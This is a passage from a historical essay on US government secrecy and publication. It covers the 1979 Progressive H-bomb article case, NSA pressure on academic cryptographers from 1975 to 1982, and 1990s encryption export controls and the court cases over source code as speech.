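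This argument has some merit. A magazine reaches more people than the few who visit a library in New Mexico, and the government should be able to correct a clerical error. But Warren relied on *Knopf v. Colby*, which depended on the difference between rumour and official disclosure, and the Los Alamos reports were official documents that the government had released. He also admitted that he did not know whether there was still a secret to protect. Under a presumption against prior restraint, that uncertainty should have favoured the magazine, but he resolved it in favour of the government.

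### Evidence that the defendants could not see

Warren decided the case on sworn written statements, without hearing the experts cross-examined. He declined to appoint an expert panel because he thought it would only add more opinions. The most sensitive statements were secret. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and were then forbidden to tell their clients what they had learned.

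In the Pentagon Papers case, according to an account that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, the government showed a judge its most serious example, a decoded enemy message whose publication would supposedly lead to American deaths. A *Washington Post* reporter named Wilson thought he recognised the text, and he found it word for word in a volume of Senate hearings he had in his bag. The government had published it three years earlier. Wilson could do this only because he knew the subject and was allowed to see the evidence. In 1979, the rules kept the people most familiar with the *Progressive* article from seeing the secret filings.

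Some of the doubts came from inside the government. In November 1977 Arthur Thomas, Livermore's classification officer, wrote to the department that a German physicist had described to Kidder an idea the United States kept secret because of its use in weapons. Thomas suspected that researchers in several other countries also knew it, and asked whether staying silent about it still served a purpose. Kidder pointed Bethe to this letter during their argument, but the public could not read it until 2001.

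The Department of Energy soon classified criticism of itself as well. In April 1979 four scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory near Chicago, wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that officials had revealed classified information in their own court statements. The department classified the letter and declassified it only on 19 March 1980, the day before a congressional hearing on the case and long after newspapers had printed it in full.

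### Hansen's letter

The magazine appealed, but the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit would not speed up the case. In July the Supreme Court declined to intervene, on the grounds that the magazine had lost any right to a fast hearing through its own delays. Two justices dissented. The appeals court heard argument on 13 September.

By then the government was losing control of the secret. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby and had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified. On 27 August he sent a long letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. In it he accused well-known scientists of leaking weapon secrets without punishment, and explained how much he had worked out himself. He had not seen Morland's article, but the House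 committee found that his letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data.

The department tried to warn every recipient it knew of. On 15 September a judge in San Francisco barred the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from printing the letter. The next day it was printed by the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin paper that officials hadn't known had a copy. On 17 September the government announced that it was dropping both cases because there was no longer anything to protect. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, records only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article as its cover story in November.

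### Why the case settled so little

The government withdrew its case, so no appeals court decided whether Warren was right. His decision was provisional, because a preliminary injunction requires the government to show only that it will probably win at trial, and there was no trial. He held that the Act was constitutional as applied to this article, but never directly addressed the idea that information can be born secret. The House Committee on Government Operations thought it arguable that he had tacitly accepted that idea.

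Zhang and Henderson call the ruling "not binding", while Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that it still provides precedent for classification decisions. Both descriptions can be right, because a trial judge's opinion doesn't bind other judges but a government lawyer can cite it, and there was very little else to cite on born-secret information. Committees in both houses of Congress held hearings but left the Act unchanged.

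In September 1980 the parties settled the remaining issues. The court released about 95 per cent of the secret filings, and Warren announced that the government would not prosecute anyone. He refused to strike his orders from the record or to award costs, so the defendants had to pay about $250,000 for their own defence. That is a large sum for a small magazine, and a publisher considering another challenge would have to expect a similar bill.

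### What six months of silence achieved

The government kept the article out of print for a little over six months. The Energy Department later described the case to Congress as a success, saying that a court had enforced the Act and that only "unfortunate factual developments" had let the information out. At a hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey argued to officials that the law had not worked, since it had failed to suppress anything. He asked whether the threat of using it was their real weapon. Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, answered that this "may very well be true". Such a threat is most useful while no higher court has ruled on the law.

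Delay can be valuable. Warren observed that Hitler's missiles came too late to affect the outcome of the war, and Bethe supported secrecy as a first line of defence even though he knew it would not last. If a country had been about to begin a hydrogen bomb programme in the spring of 1979, six months might have mattered, but nobody has produced evidence that one was. Experts dispute whether any country has built a true hydrogen bomb since then, so the rapid spread that officials feared has not happened, even with the article in libraries everywhere. This suggests that ignorance of the basic idea was not the main obstacle to building a bomb, though it doesn't prove that publication was harmless.

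The lawsuit's benefit was uncertain, but it definitely damaged the secret. Officials normally refuse to say whether an article about weapons is accurate, but Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, stated in an open court filing that Morland had correctly described the basic principles. A government weapons consultant also swore that the article went far beyond any earlier publication. The government had itself argued that the valuable information was which of the public guesses were right, and its witnesses had now made that public. The litigation also produced new secrets. In its motion to drop the case, quoted in the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, the government said that some of its secret filings were more sensitive than the article. During the case, Morland also learned enough from the Los Alamos report, Hansen's letter and other sources to publish a correction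 to his article in December.

Kidder told Bethe that the government had notified the world "with much fanfare" that an amateur had found the secret, which amply encouraged any country to try. Bethe agreed that the publicity was an incentive, but asked whether the government should then let anyone publish any major military secret for fear of drawing attention to it. Kidder said it should not, provided the government could show that the information was both important and still secret. If the government was likely to lose on that point, he said, it would have done better to let the article appear and say nothing.

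## The NSA and academic cryptography, 1975 to 1982

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects those of the American government. President Truman created it by secret memorandum in 1952, and more than thirty years later Congress had still not passed a law authorising it, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984). For most of that time the agency had little reason to worry about what private citizens knew about codes, because hardly anyone outside government studied them. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish work that NSA officials wanted to keep secret. The agency had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act to stop publication, so it tried other means.

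### Keys that strangers can share

With a traditional cipher, the sender and receiver need the same secret key, and they have to exchange it safely before sending anything else. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way round this problem, and their work began what we now call *public-key cryptography*. Two strangers openly agree on a large prime number *p* and a smaller number *g*. One of them picks a secret number *a*, raises *g* to the power *a*, divides by *p* and sends the remainder. The other does the same with a secret number *b*. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret, and again takes the remainder after dividing by *p*. Both get the same answer, because it makes no difference whether *a* or *b* comes first. They can then use that answer as a key. If the numbers were large enough, an eavesdropper who recorded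 the whole exchange had no practical way to work out the key.

In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a related system, RSA, in which people publish one key for locking messages and keep a second key secret for unlocking them. *Scientific American* described RSA that August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman and the NSA's former director for Stanford's alumni magazine.

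NSA officials worried that foreign governments might adopt ciphers the agency couldn't break, or learn from the new research that their existing ones were weak and replace them. They also worried that the research might expose flaws in American codes, which the government could not change quickly. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reported that some American coding equipment still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing codes to last through 2030. The agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material, but according to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, it still "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified." This is close to the idea that information can be born secret, which Congress had never enacted for cryptography.

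### A warning about arms exports

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member named J. A. Meyer. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on exporting weapons. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

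The regulations were broad enough to make the threat plausible. The government's list of munitions included cryptographic devices, and anyone exporting "technical data" about a listed item needed a licence, even if the data was unclassified. On a broad reading, a scientist could export data by giving a talk. A federal appeals court remarked in 1978 that technical data could include the basic principles of the diesel engine, because the list also covered military trucks. Violators faced up to two years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

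Hellman had already asked the agency's staff which subjects to avoid, and they wouldn't tell him. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that publishing was legal. As Hellman remembered it, Schwartz added that the university would defend him in court but couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University that October. Schwartz thought a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor, so Merkle and Pohlig stood on stage while Hellman presented their work. The government took no action.

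Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research. He cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. This may well be true, but Meyer's reading of the law was close to the agency's. In 1980 the NSA told a group of academics that the arms regulations authorised prior restraint on publications about cryptography.

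By then the government's own lawyers had disagreed. On 11 May 1978 John Harmon, an assistant attorney general, sent an opinion to Frank Press, the president's science adviser. He concluded that the regulations were unconstitutional "insofar as they establish a prior restraint" on cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed. Harmon had found very few court rulings to guide him. The closest comparison he could think of was nuclear secrecy, which no court had yet tested against the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. (*The Progressive* would provide the first test a year later.)

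Harmon's opinion was internal and did not bind anyone. The Justice Department never published it, and the public could not read it until a House subcommittee put it on the record in February 1980. For almost two years, researchers faced a threat of prosecution without knowing that the department responsible for prosecuting them doubted that prosecution was lawful. The State Department kept the regulations, and officials later used export licensing to control encryption software.

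### How a patent application becomes secret

The NSA had firmer legal ground when an inventor applied for a patent. A patent gives the inventor an exclusive right for a limited period in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can withhold the patent and impose a *secrecy order*, which forbids the inventor to disclose the content of the application. It can do this even if the inventor never received government money or information.

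The House Committee on Government Operations examined the patent secrecy system in detail for its 1980 report. Patent Office staff with security clearances check every application against lists of sensitive subjects supplied by the defence agencies, and show those agencies anything that might concern them. If the head of an agency believes disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order. An inventor who then wilfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and may also lose the patent application.

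An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times. The Act also let orders continue during a national emergency without review or a request for renewal, and the emergency Truman declared in December 1950, during the Korean War, kept them in force until March 1979. One application from 1933 had been under an order since 1947, at the NSA's request.

Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce only after asking for the order to be lifted. From 1958 to 1980 only three appeals reached the secretary, and in each case the order ended before a decision. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate, and the government had never prosecuted anyone for breaking one. When the committee asked whether the Act was constitutional, a Justice Department lawyer declined to say.

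The Act entitles inventors to compensation from the agency that requested the order, and they can sue if the agency offers too little. The committee called this right "more illusory than real". It counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, compared with more than 41,000 orders requested by the armed services' patent board since 1940. Claims are difficult partly because inventors have to establish what the invention would have earned, while the order forbids them to show it to possible buyers. Defence agencies argued that an inventor had lost nothing if the government was the only likely customer and hadn't used the invention. Inventors do sometimes get paid. The Federation of American Scientists' document collection *Invention Secrecy* includes a 2015 settlement that gave $63,000 to two inventors who had sued the Air Force.

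About 3,500 secrecy orders were in force in 1980. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the defence agencies, and issued 243 new orders. All but 43 of these covered applications that already carried security markings, usually because they came from the government or its contractors. Most recipients had therefore known that their work was secret, which makes the system look less alarming, but the recipients of the other 43 could have had no warning. Officials called inventors outside the defence world "John Does".

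The number of secrecy orders in force has grown since then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, gives 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. A speaker in *Your patent sucks*, a video on patents, put the number at 6,543 for fiscal 2025, including 18 new orders on private inventors. Both totals are higher than the 6,149 that the House committee reported for the end of 1958. The NSA requested only two of the 356 new orders in fiscal 2024.

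The procedure has changed much less than the numbers. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), an inventor who wants a secrecy order lifted petitions the office, which forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. The office expects about five petitions a year. In 2012 it asked for comments on withholding patents whose publication would harm the country's *economic* security, which would have clearly extended the orders beyond their original purpose. The 2025 notice still gives national security as the only ground.

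### Two orders that the NSA could not keep in place

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. A foundation that handled the university's patents applied to patent it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order. The order did not state which agency had asked for it, why the device was dangerous, how long he had to stay silent or how he could appeal.

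Davida had no idea how to comply with the order. He had learned of it by telephone, with several students in earshot. He had put some of the material in a grant proposal, and his department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it. The order required him to name the people he had sent the report to, which would have involved his colleagues. His chancellor protested to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government body that had paid for some of his work, and newspapers in several countries reported the story. In June he received a one-paragraph notice cancelling the order.

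Inman said there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if Davida had chosen to publish in academic journals. This is a rather weak defence of the order. A foreign intelligence service can read a journal as easily as a patent, so it is hard to see how the device could be too dangerous to describe in a patent but not in a journal. The difference was that the NSA had a legal power over patent applications and no comparable power over journals.

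At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Carl Nicolai and two other inventors in Seattle had developed it and hoped to sell it to the public. According to an internal NSA history quoted by a reader of the blog Schneier on Security (2021), the agency's research staff and the staff responsible for protecting American communications both opposed secrecy. One senior official pointed out that Nicolai had used well-known techniques from open sources. But the agency's Operations directorate considered the device dangerous, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". Nicolai publicly accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order that October, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980.

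Inman told Congress that the law was sound but that officials had applied it carelessly. He said a middle-level employee had been able to say no in Davida's case, and Inman himself had to make a snap decision in Nicolai's case. He also complained that Nicolai's side had used the dispute as advertising, since customers would assume that a scrambler the NSA wanted to suppress was good.

These admissions support the House committee's criticism more than they support the law. If a middle-level employee can silence a professor, and the director has to settle a disagreement among experts in a hurry, someone outside the agency should review the decision. The Patent Office had no power to do so. Davida and Nicolai got their orders lifted after public protests, but an inventor with a less interesting invention or a less active chancellor might not have.

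The committee found that Congress had never given a reason for invention secrecy in peacetime. The system had developed in wartime and now ran "without peacetime philosophy or scrutiny". The committee also noted that ordinary classification, unlike invention secrecy, requires some link between the information and the government. President Carter's 1978 executive order included that requirement but exempted the Invention Secrecy Act, so an agency could still use a secrecy order to silence an inventor whose work it had no right to classify. The committee urged Congress to settle the questions it had postponed in 1951, and asked the Patent Office to start reporting fully on secrecy orders every year.

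### Conditions on research money

Secrecy orders could not stop a researcher who wanted only to publish, but many researchers depended on government grants. In 1975 the NSA told the NSF that only the NSA had the legal authority to fund research on codes. The NSF's lawyers could find no basis for this. Two years later the NSF agreed to send the NSA its cryptography proposals for comment, but it kept the final decision and refused to accept objections without reasons.

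In an early review, the NSA missed the most important proposal and approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal history, his wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Research is often hard to control at the proposal stage because even the applicant does not know what the work will produce.

In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that the results would probably harm national security if they were published, and suggested that both men talk to the NSA about having it fund the work. Adleman protested because he was afraid that the agency would classify his research. The NSF gave him the money that December on the condition that he tell the foundation about any results that might need classification, let it review them before publication, and wait up to sixty days for a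 decision. If the government classified the results, he would have to help it collect his notes.

MIT objected to this wording in Rivest's grant. It also thought the conditions were unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Negotiations went on until September 1981, when Rivest got his grant on terms both sides accepted.

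A funder has a better claim to set conditions on research than someone who isn't paying for it, because the researcher can refuse the money. In practice, a scientist who turned down government money might have had few other sources of funding. Control through funding is also hard for outsiders to see. Corrigan-Gibbs notes that funding bodies often don't explain why they reject a proposal, and that Inman got the Office of Naval Research, a military funder, to commit to coordinating its grants with the NSA. The published record doesn't show how many proposals failed as a result.

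### From a failed law to a voluntary system

Inman asked a panel inside the agency what to do about the spread of research. The panel told him he could do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. He first tried to have a law drafted along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, quotes a public speech in which he acknowledged that some people thought the government had too much power over private cryptography, but said he was concerned that it had "too little".

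According to the internal history, his bill was "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American companies from military restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might affect academic freedom. Hellman doubted that such a law would have worked. He said researchers talk about their results long before they submit them, and could give a hundred talks before a censor saw a paper.

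Cooperation was the remaining option, so in 1980 the American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group at Inman's request. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies. The NSA proposed a law that would either require authors to submit their work before publication or punish them afterwards. It would have covered loosely defined information "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". The group rejected the proposal, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Its members had not sought security clearances, so they had never seen the NSA's evidence. They accepted as a working hypothesis that some restriction was needed.

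In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary *prepublication review*, in which authors submit their work to an official body before publishing it. The procedure had four steps:

1. The NSA would define the subjects it wanted to see, after consulting the technical societies.
2. Authors would send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
3. The NSA would reply promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could.
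4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

Authors and journals could ignore the system altogether, or take part and then refuse the changes.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic mathematics from knowledge that applied directly to real codes. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence that it needed more control. Compulsory review of academic papers never came, but he had some grounds for concern, since Pierce reports that the agency, faced with poor cooperation, threatened to enforce restrictive laws instead.

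By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two of them, and Wallerstein writes that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. He doesn't say what the authors changed.

Accounts differ on whether the system worked. Pierce called it a failure, quoting James Bamford's 1982 book on the NSA, which said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. This seems too harsh. Wallerstein estimated that the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 46 sent to the agency were a substantial share, although many of them may have come from MIT, which submitted everything. Corrigan-Gibbs found that the process lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied so quickly.

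The NSA had never been fully satisfied with the voluntary system either. Authors sent papers to the agency and to a journal at the same time, so officials worried that a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, would be published before they could object. A voluntary system is weakest against such papers because their authors have the most to lose by waiting.

### What Inman thought later

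When Inman took over the NSA, he couldn't understand why young academics cared about codes. As he remembered it, governments bought nearly all the encryption equipment, and the only other early customers were drug dealers. He went to California to ask the researchers, who told him that businesses were starting to depend on computers and that the government would not protect them.

His case for control was still serious. American codebreakers had helped the navy win the Battle of Midway in 1942, and in 1972 the NSA had read the Soviet Union's confidential negotiating positions during arms talks. Successes like these depend on the other side not knowing that its codes are weak. Hellman agreed that secrecy about cryptography had been very useful in the Second World War, but he argued that circumstances had changed and that a country whose banks and companies ran on computers would be less secure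 without good codes.

In 2014 Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people had adopted the new methods far more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could make their systems available to protect companies as well as the government. He mentioned the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter's design as an example of the harm weak commercial security could do. The NSA has also come to appreciate the researchers. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the agency's history centre, celebrates Diffie's admission to the NSA's Cryptologic Hall of Honor in 2020.

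By Inman's account, much of the harm the NSA feared did not occur because few people outside government used strong encryption, so we can infer little about what would have happened if they had. He may have been right about the danger and wrong about its timing. His stronger reason for changing his mind was that he had overlooked the benefits of good commercial codes, which the researchers had explained to him at the time.

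Hellman also had regrets, saying that in the heat of the dispute he had listened to his ego and stopped asking what was right, although on reflection he would still have done most of the same things. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, similarly said that researchers who have made a breakthrough want to tell people about it, so they are not neutral judges of whether to publish.

### An interested reviewer

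Voluntary review had a better claim to legitimacy than anything else the NSA tried. Academics helped to design it, authors could refuse, and the science adviser chose most of the appeal committee. Involving the NSA also made sense because no other body knew which results would affect codes in use. An expert's request to read a paper and suggest changes doesn't seem to violate anyone's rights if the author is free to say no.

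Authors were less free to refuse changes than they appeared, however. The NSA still maintained that the arms regulations allowed it to block publication, and it might well be reviewing the same author's next grant proposal. An author might therefore agree to a change without being persuaded that it was necessary. The review would have been more clearly voluntary if the government had first given up the claim to this power, which Harmon had found unconstitutional.

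The NSA also had an interest in the outcome. Its job was to break foreign codes and protect American ones, and encryption that protected a bank might also protect a foreign ministry. The dispute over the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the government approved for commercial use in the 1970s, suggests how the agency balanced the two. IBM had designed the cipher with a 64-bit key. The NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise cut that number by a factor of 256. In 1979 Inman called the accusation that the agency had weakened the standard "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs, citing declassified documents, judges his statements misleading at best.

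An agency with that record should not be the only judge of which research the public can safely read. The appeal committee partly addressed this, but only authors could appeal. If an author agreed to cut a result from a paper, the banks, telephone customers and other researchers who could have benefited from it had no say and would probably never find out.

Wallerstein, writing for a National Academies panel that was drawing up general criteria for restricting research, doubted that the model would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another. The agency reviewing them understood the work, and problem papers were rare. The field had stopped being that small and close-knit long before 2026, when the NSA asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research.

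## Export controls on encryption software in the 1990s

The arms-export rules that had worried Stanford's lawyers in 1977 were still in force in the 1990s, when anyone could copy encryption software onto a floppy disk. Americans could write, sell and use any encryption program within the United States, but to send it abroad they needed permission from the State Department office that also licensed exports of tanks and radar systems.

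### How a program became a munition

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president decides which goods count as "defense articles", and the State Department publishes them as the Munitions List. The list included software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy". Until 1983 it covered every cryptographic product, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested. Officials then began moving some products to the Commerce Department's more lenient list of dual-use goods. In 1992 they agreed with a software trade association to move mass-market programs too, if their secret keys were no longer than 40 bits.

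The State Department could take as long as it liked over a licence for a product on its list, and could refuse it on very general grounds. A product on the Commerce list usually needed only one government review. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which intelligence officials accepted they could not prevent. The other was to let the government learn about new products in detail and influence their design, since every exporter had to ask permission.

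The rules in force from the end of 1996 defined "export" very broadly. An American exported encryption software by putting it on a website that foreigners could reach, unless she took steps to keep them out. She could also export it by showing it to a foreign colleague in her own office.

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, was the best-known person to get into trouble over the export controls. In 1991 he released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary people public-key encryption for their email. It soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had broken the law. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, swore in a later lawsuit that he had censored his own work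 during this period for fear of the regulations.

### The book and the disk

In February 1994, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included the source code (the human-readable program text) for several ciphers. Within three weeks, the department answered that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a defense article. He appealed twice within the department and lost the second appeal in June 1995.

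Karn sued, and Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the executive put on the Munitions List, so Richey would not consider whether the disk belonged there. He could still hear constitutional claims. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code, but upheld the rule. He reasoned that the government was trying to keep foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages and did not object to any idea on the disk. Karn argued that the ciphers were already available abroad, but Richey refused to "scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision".

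Richey also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn admitted that typing or scanning the code took more time and effort than using the disk. The distinction makes more sense as a way to slow down the general public, since most people will not type in a program from a book, than as a way to keep the ciphers from a foreign government, which could surely have someone type them in. It depended on copying from paper remaining tedious. The Commerce Department later reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a version of PGP from printed books and turned it back into a working program.

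### What a 40-bit key protected

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, a 56-bit key about 72 quadrillion (65,536 times as many), and a 128-bit key about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it in the same time with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tried about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would have taken 15 days, every 56-bit key roughly 2,750 years, and every 128-bit key about 10²⁵ years. A year later the company RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 networked computers.

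The National Research Council looked for the analysis behind the 40-bit limit and found none. It thought the number was most likely a political compromise. The State Department had published the detailed conditions in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

The limit applied only to exports, but it weakened software inside the United States too. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in American shops and offered a 40-bit version online, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans downloaded the weaker version because it was easier to get. Microsoft planned to ship one version of Windows NT worldwide, with 40-bit encryption. American customers could replace the weak component, but many were unlikely to do so.

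Officials also extended the controls to products that contained no encryption. The State Department and the NSA claimed authority over programs with a "socket" into which users could plug their own encryption, although the regulations did not mention such programs. Kerberos, a system for checking the identity of computer users, could encrypt messages as a secondary feature. Most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code to avoid breaking the rules, including the code needed for identity checks.

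Some of the damage lasted much longer than the rules. Under the 1992 conditions, exported programs could also use public keys of at most 512 bits to exchange secret keys. Public keys must be much longer than secret keys to be equally strong, because attackers have better methods than trying every possibility. Developers built these weak "export" options into the software that secures web connections, and many servers still supported them in 2015. A browser and a server begin a connection by agreeing on an encryption method. The FREAK flaw let an attacker on the network alter these opening messages so that the server offered a 512-bit key, which some browsers wrongly accepted. By then anyone could rent enough computing power to break such a key in hours for about $100. A related flaw, Logjam, let an attacker weaken the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had invented. Many servers used the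 same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and reuse it against all of them.

These attacks worked on people whose own software supported strong encryption. Engineers could have deleted the old, weak encryption options years earlier, so the regulations were not the only cause. But the options existed because of the regulations, and they remained in software after the rules were repealed.

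### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that would have made wiretapping harder. The government responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but gave the government a way to decrypt calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. The NSA kept the cipher secret, so outsiders could not freely examine it.

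Almost all the written comments on the Clipper proposal opposed it, according to the National Research Council, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few people outside the government bought one. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how a user could make the chip encrypt a conversation without giving the police a usable way to decrypt it. Clipper's bigger problem was that customers had little reason to choose it. Foreign buyers had no reason to want a telephone whose keys the U.S. government held, and criminals could use something else.

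### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a text into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse. He thought this was silly, because anyone could build a cipher out of a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to prove it. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still told him that he needed a licence to export the code, his instructions in English, and his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

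Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, the first such ruling according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That December she ruled that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in August 1997 she ruled the same about the Commerce Department system that replaced it.

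The government appealed and lost by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression protected by the First Amendment. She reasoned that cryptographers write code to state ideas precisely, as mathematicians write equations. The government's lawyers objected that code, unlike a recipe, can directly control a machine. Fletcher replied that people write source code partly for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into *object code*, a string of ones and zeros. She added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

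A licensing system for speech must at least set a short deadline for decisions and allow prompt review by a court. The Commerce rules gave officials 90 days, but no deadline applied if they referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. Fletcher therefore found the system unconstitutional. She stressed that her ruling was narrow, since she did not hold that all software is expressive and left open whether object code is protected.

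Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, thought exporting source code was closer to conduct than to speech. He wrote that most people who obtain an encryption program want to use it, not discuss it, so Bernstein should have challenged the controls as they applied to his own work instead of attacking the whole system. Nelson was probably right about most users. But the government had offered no evidence to rebut Bernstein's experts, who testified that cryptographers often use code to communicate.

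Junger wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. A trial judge held that the First Amendment did not protect the code, because its function outweighed its expressive content. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and held that source code is protected speech. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court also said that national security could justify restricting code if the government showed that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it. It sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

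*Junger* is the only one of these appeals court decisions on code as speech that survived as precedent. It protects source code but does not settle when the government may restrict it. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger group of judges, and its order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed the rules first. Patel's rulings can persuade other judges but do not bind them. People who cite *Bernstein* as establishing that code is speech are therefore citing a withdrawn opinion. In *Karn v. US Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without reaching the constitutional question.

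Bernstein then challenged the new rules. A government lawyer told Judge Patel that officials would not enforce several of them, and did not want researchers at conferences "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm". In 2003 Patel dismissed the case because Bernstein faced no concrete threat. She did not decide whether the current rules were constitutional, as Bernstein explained in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), so he had to rely on the government's promise.

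### Why the government gave way

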